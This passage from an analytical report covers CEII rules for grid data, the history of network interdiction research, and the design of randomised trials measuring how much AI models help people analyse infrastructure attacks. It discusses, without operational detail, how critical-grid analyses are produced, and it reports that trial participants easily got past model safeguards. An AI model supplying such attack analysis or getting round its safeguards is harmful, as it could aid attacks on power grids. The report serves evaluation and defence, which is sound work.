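Like Gorman's map, FERC's grid model probably did not rely only on public inputs. Staff told the inspectors that it included information from industry, which the agency had historically treated as CEII.

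Even if every input had been on a public website, somebody would still have had to choose a method, settle the assumptions, run the simulations and interpret the results. FERC named eight people who ran the software, and the same records show that the first results took only weeks. A team like FERC's could therefore quickly get from the public inputs to the conclusion, but someone without the training, software or colleagues would have found it practically out of reach.

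Withholding such a conclusion doesn't hinder anyone who could have reached it unaided, but it can greatly hinder everyone else. Applying RAND's filters to the finished study rather than to its sources would have marked it as both useful and hard to replace. An AI model that only retrieves the public documents gives a novice little help. A model that could do the engineers' work would supply the conclusion, and a test that checks only whether the model reveals non-public facts would not detect this.

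The August ruling is a reason not to assume that every confident conclusion is this valuable. Specialists with a proper grid model produced a result that other specialists thought depended on implausible assumptions. A novice who gets a list of critical sites from a leaked study or a chatbot can't tell whether it is reliable or has the same problem.

### How CEII works

CEII grew out of the same withdrawals that led to RAND's study. After September 11, 2001, FERC removed documents from its online library that were likely to contain detailed specifications of critical infrastructure, and told people to file freedom of information requests instead. The law usually exempted such material from release, so people with a good reason to see it often had no way to get it. In 2003 FERC's Order No. 630 created CEII as a category closed to the public but open to people with a legitimate need.

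The substation study fitted the CEII category badly because FERC had designed it for documents that companies submitted, not for analyses by its own staff. The study's legal protection was also weak. FERC had denied the journalists' requests under exemptions for internal deliberations and law enforcement records, but one of its own lawyers noted that the Justice Department had not endorsed using the law enforcement exemption. The inspector general also confirmed that there was apparently no penalty for disclosing such material after leaving the government.

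Congress dealt with much of this in the FAST Act of 2015, a transport law with a section on grid security. The act exempts CEII from freedom of information requests, whether a federal agency generated the information or received it. Either FERC or the Secretary of Energy can designate information as CEII. FERC implemented these provisions in 2016 with Order No. 833. According to FERC's summary, the order set criteria for designation, banned unauthorised disclosure, and introduced sanctions for employees and certain others who knowingly break the ban. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* called the act's provisions "both a vindication and a rebuke" of Wellinghoff's campaign.

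Owners and operators can get data about their own facilities directly from FERC's staff. Anyone else files a request and signs a non-disclosure agreement. FERC has separate agreements for the general public, journalists, consultants, and federal and state employees. It also checks that the person is a legitimate requester who poses no security risk. Approval lasts until the end of the calendar year.

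FERC's *Step 1*, the page that sets out these agreements, shows how much control the agency keeps after release. Under the general agreement a recipient:

- may use the data only for the purpose given in the request
- may discuss it only with people approved to receive the identical material
- must report a data breach within two business days
- must return or destroy the data within 15 days if FERC asks in writing

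FERC can audit recipients, and violations can bring fines of up to $25,000 a day. Journalists sign a version that strongly encourages, but does not require, them to consult FERC's lawyers before publishing.

The general agreement is less clear about conclusions. A recipient may use CEII "as foundation for advice provided to others" as long as the advice does not disclose the data. Notes and derivative documents are restricted if they copy or reveal CEII. These terms suit an engineer who tells a client that a proposed wind farm can connect to the grid, but they work less well for a short finding like FERC's in 2013, which could be more sensitive than the pages of data behind it while reproducing almost none of that data.

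The general location of a facility remains public because the definition of CEII excludes it. The law therefore draws the line roughly between the map and the analysis, and the events of 2014 suggest that this is the right place for it. But the CEII rules protect only information the government holds. Under Order No. 833, information that FERC's staff look at but never take into custody cannot be CEII.

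### The 2026 petition

In June 2026 six grid operators and eight utilities asked FERC to strengthen its protections for sensitive infrastructure information. The Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) points out that FERC had not updated the rule since 2016. The petitioners' main complaint is that FERC's protections don't apply when grid companies, developers and consultants exchange the same kind of information among themselves, which they do constantly and often because FERC requires it. As a result, strict handling in one region achieves little if a neighbouring region is careless with overlapping data.

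New York's grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 access requests a year, mostly from developers who want to connect new projects. The petitioners want recipients to attest that they are following the security rules they agreed to, and they want FERC to require fuller reasons from people who ask for access. They also point to Texas, where the grid operator can restrict its most sensitive material more tightly than the rest. Some AI developers now use a similar graded approach for their models.

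According to the petition, marking a document as CEII protects it little more than marking it "confidential", but brings harsher consequences for anyone who mishandles it. Companies therefore have a reason to use "confidential" even for material that should be marked CEII.

The petitioners mention AI mainly as a threat to security in general, but they also argue that disclosures that look low-risk one at a time "may compound" as advanced analytic techniques are applied to the accumulated data. A group of grid planners similarly told FERC in 2020 that data that might not have been enough to plan an attack in the past could become enough as technology advanced. FERC made no changes in response. Neither group cited a case of anyone combining disclosures in this way, and the petitioners have an interest in the outcome because they would gain more say over who sees their data.

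Their reasoning is sound, within limits. As with Gorman's map, as analysis gets easier, protection depends more on restricting the inputs. The Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners concede that excessive restrictions could delay new power lines and grid connections, and that universities need timely access to CEII for research that makes the grid more secure. A researcher who works entirely from public data and never submits the results to a federal agency doesn't need FERC's permission to publish them.

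## What network interdiction research has published

Researchers have long published openly on network interdiction, the study of how a network degrades when it loses parts. The field belongs to operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that helps organisations plan and allocate resources. A typical study estimates how much service a network would still deliver if some of its parts failed and its operator worked around them as well as possible. The operator's response matters because most networks have some spare capacity. Closing a road does little harm if drivers have another route, so an owner deciding what to protect needs to know which losses would still do harm after everyone had adapted.

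The Center for Infrastructure Defense's *What We Do* explains how a research group at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university, applies this to electricity, water, traffic and data. The group does not try to guess what an adversary wants. It assumes he is intelligent and will do as much harm as his capabilities allow, an approach it calls conservative but prudent. The assumption suits a decision about what to protect, but it describes an attacker who understands the network and makes no mistakes, and few real attackers do both. An interdiction result is the worst case within a model, and estimating uplift also requires knowing how likely a particular person is to get anywhere near it.

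### A secret railway study

The earliest work in this line had an explicitly offensive military purpose. In 1955 the mathematician Ted Harris and a retired general, Frank Ross, studied the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe for the US Air Force, using data from secret Central Intelligence Agency reports. The cover of their report, *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (1955), is marked secret and carries a warning about the espionage laws. According to Schrijver's *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012), they wanted to help commanders judge how much air attacks were reducing an enemy's ability to move troops and supplies.

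The study stayed secret until May 1999, when the Pentagon declassified it at Schrijver's request, but its mathematical method had been public for more than forty years. Harris had passed the underlying question to two colleagues at RAND, L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson, who published it in the 1950s as a problem about how much traffic a railway could carry between two cities. Harris and Ross had been more interested in how to cut the railway, but the two questions are closely related, and the published one became a standard topic in mathematics. A Soviet planner, A. N. Tolstoi, had published his own study of cargo on the same railways in 1930, to find ways of shortening journeys.

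In passages that Schrijver quotes, Harris and Ross called estimating the capacity of a single railway line "largely an art" and said that very few people had the experience or talent for it. Once an expert had made the estimates, "relatively inexperienced assistants" could compute the results from work sheets. Another RAND researcher, A. W. Boldyreff, thought a ten-year-old could learn the calculation in a few minutes.

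Harris recalled in 1996 that modelling the railway as a network made no sense at first, because there was no reason to treat the points where lines crossed as special. Ross, who had been chief of the Army's Transportation Corps in Europe, realised that the model should use the railway's administrative districts as its units. Without Ross, a mathematician might have calculated correctly from the wrong model. Harris and Ross also rejected a more exact calculation, partly because they could not get data accurate enough to justify it.

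### From enemy supply lines to the home grid

The Center for Infrastructure Defense dates the modern field to *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), a paper by Kevin Wood, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School. In Wood's problem, an enemy tries to move as much as possible through a network, and an interdictor with limited resources attacks the network to stop him. The interdictor was still the friendly side. Other work in the 1990s treated drug smuggling routes the same way.

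After 2001, researchers asked the same question with a terrorist group as the attacker and their own country as the operator. In *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004) looked for the most disruptive attacks that a group with limited resources could make on a power grid. The US Department of Justice and the research offices of the Navy and Air Force paid for the work. Its stated purpose was defensive. By studying attacks on power grids, the researchers wrote, "we will ultimately understand how to make them less vulnerable".

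The researchers tested their method on standard grids that engineers use to compare techniques, and wrote that these did not represent particular systems. According to the official record, the paper was approved for public release with no limit on distribution. The model left out attacks on the grid's control computers and the cascading outages that can follow the first damage. These simplifications were reasonable for a new method, but they meant that even a reader with accurate data on a real grid would have got an incomplete answer.

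Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied the approach more widely, to make infrastructure more resilient against terrorist attacks. The school's catalogue lists the paper as a work of the US government and names no outside sponsor. The paper's examples are an oil reserve, a section of border and an electrical transmission system. It also reports general lessons from many "red-team" exercises, in which analysts play the attacker. The teams gathered open-source data on real infrastructure and used it to find weak points or plan a defence. The Center for Infrastructure Defense now counts more than 150 such analyses.

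In those exercises, trained people routinely did the kind of aggregation that worried Sean Gorman's critics. Open sources gave the analysts enough to work with, which suggests that the baseline for a skilled team is high. The exercises don't show how a less skilled person would have done with the same sources, and the paper's summary does not report how often system owners agreed with the findings.

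*The VEGA Project*, the Naval Postgraduate School's list of its publications on power grids, shows roughly which kinds of work the researchers restricted and which they published openly. The US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security sponsored the project. Seven of the 15 theses and technical reports on the list are restricted, and five of those seven have titles that refer to real grids. The open ones mainly describe methods, several of them tested only on standard networks.

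Open papers do not always use invented grids. In 2009, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick published a test of their method on a regional US grid, which the abstract does not name. Using an unnamed real grid protects it less than using an invented one would, but it gives better evidence that the method can handle a system of realistic size. Utilities had reason to want that evidence, because the grids they run are much larger than standard test networks.

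Nearly half of the 15 are master's theses. A student with a quantitative degree could make a useful contribution within a master's programme, supervised by the people who had invented the methods. The work therefore takes far less than a lifetime's expertise, but much more than an afternoon of searching online.

### The Dalian paper

In spring 2009 Wang Jianwei, a graduate student at Dalian University of Technology in China, and his professor, Rong, published "Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid" in the journal *Safety Science*. They used a simplified network model to study how one failure might lead to others. Unlike the Naval Postgraduate School's 2004 paper, their paper names a real country's grid in its title.

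The first alarm came from the technology press. InternetNews.com's *U.S. Reviewing Cyber Threat to Power Grid* called the paper startling and presented it as a warning about cyberterrorism, although the paper was about the grid as a network, not the computers that control it. John Verrico, a Homeland Security spokesman, told the site that the department would examine how realistic the model was, but that it was already rolling out new technology to address the threat.

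A year later the paper came up at a congressional hearing that was mostly about internet censorship and a recent cyberattack on Google. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript for 10 March 2010, Larry Wortzel, a member of a federal commission on China, mentioned the paper in his written testimony but not in his opening remarks. Ed Royce, a Republican from California, said it should jump out at all the Californians present and described it as a study of how to attack a small part of the grid so that the whole West Coast grid would fail. Royce then asked about intelligence priorities and Wortzel answered, but neither man discussed whether the method would work.

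The New York Times telephoned Wang, who was surprised to learn that a witness had described him to Congress as a potential cyberwarrior. Memex's *For 'attack' read 'protect'* reproduces part of the story. The Times quoted Wortzel as describing a failure across "the entire U.S." rather than the West Coast alone. Wang replied that researchers in his field usually say "attack" so that "you can see what would happen", and that his goal was a safer network. Independent American scientists who read the paper told the Times that it was a conventional technical exercise and that nobody could use it to take down a power grid.

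*Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in U.S* (China Digital Times, 2010), which carries another part of the story, reports that Wortzel still thought the researchers' intention almost did not matter, because "now that vulnerability is out there all over China". Specialists in network science disagreed. Nart Villeneuve, a Canadian security researcher, warned that interpreting a country's every move as hostile "builds paranoia into the system".

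Wortzel had a point about intention. A paper gives its readers the same information whatever its authors meant, so neither Wang's good faith nor the defensive purpose stated in the American papers can show that publication was safe. But Wortzel mistook a vulnerability in a model for a vulnerability in the grid. To know whether Wang and Rong had given attackers anything useful, he needed to ask whether their model was right and whether it added to methods that American researchers had already published with government money.

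### Simple models and real grids

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, examined whether topological models could be trusted. These models treat the grid as a diagram of points and links and largely ignore the physics. Physical laws determine how electricity divides among the available lines, so losing one part can change the flow in places that are not next to it on the diagram.

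Hines and colleagues noted that Wang and Rong had used data similar to that of an earlier American paper but reached the opposite conclusion about which parts of the grid mattered most. Both papers had attracted attention from government and the media, and an official who relied on both would have had incompatible lists of what to guard.

With funding from the US National Science Foundation, the researchers simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in one standard test network. They compared two simple measures of damage with the size of the blackout in a simulation that approximated the physics. The measures showed some similar trends when averaged over many runs, but often disagreed in individual runs. The correlation between one simple measure and blackout size was about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so that measure accounted for less than a quarter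 of the variation. The kind of loss that looked most dangerous also depended on the measure.

The researchers concluded that simple network models can mislead when used alone, and that owners who relied on them might spend protection money in the wrong places. The study compared models with each other and did not test them against real blackouts. The researchers acknowledged that all power system models simplify, including their own, and they made their advice to grid owners conditional on their results being close to those of an ideal model.

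"Misleading" is a weaker verdict than the one the Times's scientists gave. A model that gets the general trends partly right can still be useful to some people, but someone who needs to know about one particular case can't rely on it. The disagreement came to light because all the papers were public, but outside specialists couldn't test the assumptions of the 2013 federal substation study before its results began to influence policy.

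### From a published method to a valid result

The baseline for measuring AI uplift already includes this literature. A model's summary of a published method saves reading time and may make a difficult paper easier to follow, but it doesn't give the reader a valid result about a real network.

The missing pieces include data, which Hines and colleagues had to go through FERC's vetting to get. The errors RAND noted in public location data also matter more in network analysis than on an ordinary map, because one wrong or missing connection can change which parts of a network look important.

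The history above suggests that modelling skill consists largely of choosing what to represent and what to leave out. Ross did this when he chose districts over junctions. Wang and Rong's choices passed peer review, yet their conclusion conflicted with other research. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have argued that many studies of threats to the grid still fall short in this respect, because most assume normal operating conditions and many treat computers and physical equipment separately even though the two affect each other. They want more plausible assumptions about what attackers can do, and shared benchmarks.

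A model's results also need checking. A utility can compare the model with its own records of how the grid behaved and ask its control-room staff whether the results make sense. Outsiders usually can't do either, and even specialists disagreed about the federal study's results.

The opposing view is that AI may supply some of this skill, as earlier tools did. The 1955 work sheets let assistants do part of an expert's job, and in 2003 a master's thesis on the Naval Postgraduate School list added a graphical interface to the group's software to help users understand the consequences of an attack. AI agents can now write programs and operate specialised software, so turning a published method into working code is probably much easier than it was for those students. A model can also suggest which assumptions to question, as a supervisor would. If it does this well, it supplies the part of the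 work that Harris and Ross thought would always need a specialist.

The evidence for that last step is indirect, because there seems to be no published trial in which specialists judge how well people analyse a realistic infrastructure network with and without AI. The biology result on troubleshooting laboratory protocols suggests that AI help can extend to judgement, and DAPLab's tax benchmark suggests the opposite, but neither task is much like modelling a grid. A failed protocol gives its user some feedback and a tax return has a correct answer, but an outsider's list of critical parts may look just as convincing when it is wrong.

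AI could therefore greatly increase the number of people who can produce an interdiction analysis, while increasing the number who can produce a correct one by much less. Any measurement of uplift in this area has to distinguish between these two groups. If assessors score a report on whether it is complete and well argued, they will count a polished report that copies a misleading method as a success.

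How much a network model's errors matter depends on what the attacker needs. RAND expected attackers to settle for a good-enough target, and they would have little use for a model, with or without AI. A model is more useful to an attacker who needs a failure to spread, but its errors also matter more in that case. Skilled AI help would matter most between these cases, where a rough analysis could still be better than guesswork. Nobody has published an estimate of how many attackers are in this middle group.

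### Invented grids

Researchers need realistic networks to develop and compare methods, but publishing results for a real network can expose its weaknesses. One solution is a synthetic grid, an invented network that resembles a real one in size, structure and behaviour but does not correspond to any actual equipment. The test grids that Salmeron and colleagues used in 2004 were small, generic versions of this idea. Researchers can publish a larger synthetic grid in full along with their results, so others can repeat the work and find mistakes, which they could not do with restricted data.

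Hines and colleagues used real grid data but deleted the locations before running their simulations, so their results did not identify places on a map. This method preserves the behaviour of a real grid, which an invented network can only imitate, but it offers less protection than an invented network because the pattern of connections is still real. Other researchers who want to repeat the study also have to apply for the data themselves.

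A synthetic grid is more useful the more closely it resembles real ones. The 2010 results show that resemblance is hard to judge, because two networks can look alike as diagrams and still behave differently when something fails. Builders therefore have to match the electrical behaviour as well as the layout, and they need access to real data to check the match. If they copy a real grid too closely, the synthetic grid begins to reveal details of the real one. A utility also can't use synthetic results directly to protect its grid. It has to repeat the analysis privately on its own system to learn which equipment to guard.

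An invented grid is also a natural proxy task for studying AI uplift, because participants could work on it without producing a plan against a real one. Specialists could analyse the grid beforehand and score answers against their own analysis. But participants would start with a complete and accurate network, which an outsider studying a real grid would not have. The trial would therefore measure what AI adds to the modelling, but not what it adds to finding the data and noticing errors in it.

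## How to measure what a model adds

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. Organisers can use an invented network to make the task safe, but they still have to decide which threat the task represents, whom to recruit, and what the comparison group may use. Most experience with such trials comes from biology, software and office work.

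### The six-step framework

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2024 for judging how much risk an open-weight model adds, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download and run. They adapted it from computer security, where analysts describe the attacker before they discuss the defences. Applied to infrastructure, the steps are roughly these:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and what skills and money that person has. "AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure" is too broad, because a lone novice and a state-backed team start from such different positions.
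2. Describe the risk that exists without the model, including whatever public maps, engineering studies and interdiction papers already make possible.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spare capacity, guards and restricted data.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the situation in steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the same models.
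6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An uplift trial provides part of the evidence for step 4. It measures how much better people do a task with the model, but not how many of them would attempt an attack or what damage would follow.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but isn't enough by itself to show that open models have increased the risk.

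They also applied the framework to one kind of cyber risk, the use of open models to find software flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That judgment was fair in February 2024 but is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Calling the risk low today would require a new assessment, because the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in published flaws in 2026 put those assumptions in doubt, even though they don't prove that attackers have gained more than defenders. The 2024 assessment also didn't cover the analysis of physical networks.

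### Choosing the participants

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* groups 33 guidelines under five principles. A trial should measure the ability it is meant to measure, show that AI access caused the difference, state which people and tasks its results apply to, have enough data to support its conclusions, and let outsiders check the work. The guidelines draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set improves research.

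The threat from step 1 determines who should take part. A trial about lone novices needs people without engineering training, while a trial about small skilled groups needs people who could already follow a paper on network interdiction. An average across both groups would not show how much the model helps either one. Comparing the effect between groups takes roughly four times as many participants as measuring the overall effect, so organisers with a limited budget may do better to study one group properly.

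Real attackers won't volunteer for uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such studies or were running them in mid-2025. Seven of the 16 studies discussed were at least partly about misuse. The practitioners relied on students, professionals and other stand-ins, whose motives differ from an attacker's. A volunteer paid by the hour may abandon a frustrating task that a determined attacker would return to for months.

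Skill with AI also varies, and it changes quickly. One interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A trial that accurately measures beginners' uplift today can therefore underestimate their uplift next year, even if the model stays the same. Organisers should test AI skill before assigning participants to groups, and either train everybody or report the results by skill level.

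### Choosing the baseline arms

An arm is a group of participants who all get the same tools. An infrastructure trial should have three:

- public documents and a search engine
- the same, plus an older AI model that people can already use
- the same, plus the new model

All participants should have the same files, deadline and budget. The guidelines also recommend interfaces that are identical except for the AI, because otherwise the effect of a better-designed interface could be mistaken for an effect of the model.

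The search-only arm is becoming artificial, since search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, which organisers have to block. The older-model arm is closer to what people actually have, but the search-only arm is still useful as a fixed reference point. One practitioner warned Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which researchers keep moving the baseline to the latest tools and so fail to notice how far absolute ability has risen.

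A model can also change during a trial. A cybersecurity practitioner described planning a study around a public model that began refusing more requests after an update, with no way to get the earlier version back. If participants start at different times, some will in effect have used a different model. Organisers should get the developer to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. If that isn't possible, an update that reaches everyone in the arm at once distorts the comparison less, although the result then applies to a changing system.

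Trial organisers have to choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Leaving them on tests the product as sold, while turning them off shows what the model could do for someone who had got round them. The difference may be small, since 89.6% of participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

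### A harmless task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, put safety first among their criteria for a proxy task, a harmless task that requires the same skills as a harmful one. The materials had to be safe, and so did anything a confused beginner could plausibly make from them by mistake.

For infrastructure, the equivalent is a task whose best answer would be useless against any real system. Participants might get a folder of records about an invented town's bus network, some of them out of date or contradictory, and have to recommend which services to keep running during a shortage of drivers. They would need to find the relevant records, combine them, estimate the consequences for passengers and check the result. Specialists would work out the answer beforehand. Because the records are messy, the task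 would test participants' checking, which a clean invented grid doesn't. The organisers should write the task from scratch and confirm that the network doesn't copy a real one. They should also keep the task off the internet, since a few participants in the written biology trial found some of the test questions there.

We may learn little from such a task, even if it is safe. A cybersecurity practitioner asked Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Before the test, specialists who protect real networks should judge how closely the skills it requires match those needed for a real attack, and say what they would conclude from a high or a low score. Even a well-matched task covers only one route to harm, so a model that doesn't help with the bus network might still help with something the organisers left out.

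The task also has to be the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted one that almost nobody could complete without AI, since a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. But if hardly anyone succeeds in either arm, the trial also provides little information. A pilot with a few dozen people would help avoid both problems. So would splitting the task into stages and providing a correct starting point for each, so that someone who fails the first stage can still attempt the second. At least some participants should do the whole task without these starting points, because the trial also needs to measure errors that carry over from one stage to the next.

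### What to score

Counting how many sensitive facts a model reveals is of little use when the facts are public. A trial should record four other outcomes.

Time and cost are the easiest things to measure, though time saved should count only when the answer is right. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, calls for timing people on about 50 tasks with each new model, for roughly $10,000 a round. The unassisted times would only be estimates, so there would be no true control group. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used random assignment in a study of five researchers who tried to reproduce the computations in 20 papers. With AI agents, they worked faster and recovered better when they got stuck. All five were also co-authors of the paper. They had no answer key, so the results don't show whether the faster work was correct.

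Correct synthesis means combining the records into the right conclusion. Graders should compare each report's conclusion with the specialists' answer and give no credit for polish. They should not know which arm produced each report. At least two graders should score the same reports so that the organisers can check how closely the graders agree.

The organisers can measure how well participants detect errors by planting known mistakes in the fictional records, then counting how many each person finds and how many correct records they wrongly reject. They should also ask participants how confident they are. A model that raises participants' confidence but not their accuracy does harm in ordinary work, though it might help protect everyone else when the user is an attacker.

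For novices, the most important outcome is how many people complete a task with AI that they would otherwise fail. No trial can observe the same person attempting the same fresh task both with and without AI, so organisers have to infer this number from the difference in success rates between groups. If 20% succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, at least 15% of people succeed because of it. The share could be higher if the model also misled some people who would have succeeded alone.

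A study of harmless work offers a pattern for measuring what a model adds. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools, randomly choosing which of them could use AI. Some tasks were deliberately beyond the apprentices' training, and on those AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains were generally larger for apprentices who were better at using AI.

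In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science problems outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group but below expert data scientists, and afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. A trial should likewise test participants after they lose access to the model. If their ability depends on having the model, a company can remove it by closing their accounts, unless they have downloaded an open-weight model.

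### Randomisation and contamination

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in unmeasured characteristics. With fewer than 500 people, chance can still put most of the engineers in one arm, so the guidelines recommend grouping participants by expertise and AI skill, then randomising within each group.

Even a careful study can't estimate uplift without randomisation. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student, a beginner with AI, through a set of competition exercises and compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had attempted them earlier. The student was also one of the two researchers. Only 31% of the comparison group said they had no experience of integrating AI into their workflow, so the group wasn't an AI-free baseline. Schachner and Wachter ran no significance tests because they had only a single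 case. The study is informative about how a beginner learns, which was its purpose.

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm use AI anyway. One practitioner contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group would probably have no way to get the drug. Participants can also share methods across arms. The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, separate sessions and an amnesty at the end that lets people admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Incentives matter as much as monitoring, because a prize for the best answer also encourages cheating.

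Participants will always know whether they have a chatbot, and knowing may make some of them try harder. The organisers can at least avoid telling the graders and analysts which participants had one. They can also log how long everyone works, which helps separate the chatbot's effect from that of extra effort.

### A worked example

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm. 20 people complete the task correctly with search alone, 30 with an older model, and 35 with the new one.

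| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model against search alone | 15 points | about 3 to 27 | about 0.02 |
| New model against older model | 5 points | about −8 to 18 | about 0.45 |
| Older model against search alone | 10 points | about −2 to 22 | about 0.10 |

The interval comes from a standard formula:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. For the first row, the square root is about 0.062, which gives a margin of about 12 points either side of 15. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference.

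The new model's 15-point gain over search alone is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.005, since the 99.5% interval runs from about −2 to 32 points and includes zero. The guidelines set the stricter threshold for novel causal claims about AI because the field is young and an early false alarm could set a bad precedent. They also recommend grading the strength of evidence rather than treating any threshold as a simple pass or fail, and this result would count as suggestive.

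A strict threshold guards against false alarms, but in safety work a missed danger may be the worse mistake. Researchers should therefore use the threshold only to decide whether they can claim to have established an effect. Someone deciding on precautions should look at the whole interval, which extends to a gain of 27 points, so a developer would be wrong to report this trial as showing "no uplift".

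The 15-point difference measures what AI adds in general, and the 5-point difference measures what this release adds. If the older model is open-weight, withholding the new one can't bring the success rate back to 20%, so a decision about release depends mainly on the 5 points. If the same company runs both models and could restrict both, the 15 points matter as well.

The trial gives only a very rough estimate of those 5 points. The new model might add 18 points over the old one, or it might be worse. Readers could easily miss this because the new model's advantage over search is statistically significant at the 0.05 level and the older model's is not. That makes the new model look clearly better than the old one, which the direct comparison doesn't support.

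Recruiting more people would help, but the organisers may not be able to afford enough of them. They would need about 230 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference at the 0.005 threshold, and about 2,300 per arm for a true 5-point difference. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants in total. A trial of ordinary size can therefore detect a large effect of AI in general, but it will rarely show whether one release is slightly more helpful than the last.

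The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who dropped out or cheated, because removing them can undo the randomisation. Cheating still biases the result. If a tenth of the search-only group used the new model and did as well with it as the people assigned to it, that group's expected success rate would rise from 20% to 21.5%, and the apparent gain would shrink from 15 points to 13.5. A second analysis can estimate the effect among people who followed the rules. The organisers should register both analyses, and the main comparison, before they see any results.

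### What the biology trials teach

Kapoor and colleagues cited two null results in 2024, one from Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND and one from Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Both studies compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet, on tasks that involved planning and finding information. Neither study included laboratory work, and the models they tested are now far out of date.

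Romero-Severson and colleagues compared two groups of five employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had laboratory experience. One group had the internet and the other also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed a safe procedure, compared with one of the five without it. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, would arise by chance about half the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. The reported total for the group without AI after two attempts is three of five, but the individual attempts described in the paper add up to two successes.

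A decision about releasing a model needs at least a rough estimate of how much the model helps. The researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed description and give up on statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. But studies randomise large groups because people vary. The researchers are right that watching ten people closely can show where a model helps or misleads. In early tests, for example, instructions from a version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

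The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models with their safety classifiers off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The organisers blocked AI tools and messaging on the control group's devices and kept the two groups in separate rooms. In the exit survey, only four people in the control group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Graders didn't know whose samples they were testing.

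The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed it. The difference was not significant, but this is not good evidence that the models were useless. The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% to succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

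The organisers learned much more by also recording partial progress, where the results differed from those for final completion. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded stages. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely for those models and those novices, but a moderate benefit or a slight harm remains possible.

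On one of the individual tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Neither result meets the 0.005 standard. A developer and a critic could each pick the result that suited them, which is a good reason to name the main analysis in advance, as Hong and colleagues did.

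### From better plans to better performance

AI appears to have improved how well people answer questions much more than how well they carry out the work. The written biology trial tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, using several of the same models as the laboratory trial. The novices were far more accurate with AI, and they outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. In the laboratory trial, AI produced no detectable gain in completing the core sequence.

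In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the chat logs and notebooks and found that a lack of hands-on skill only partly explained what held the novices back. One task began with a step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original scoring credited 56 people in the AI arm with getting it right, but many of them had asked for several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

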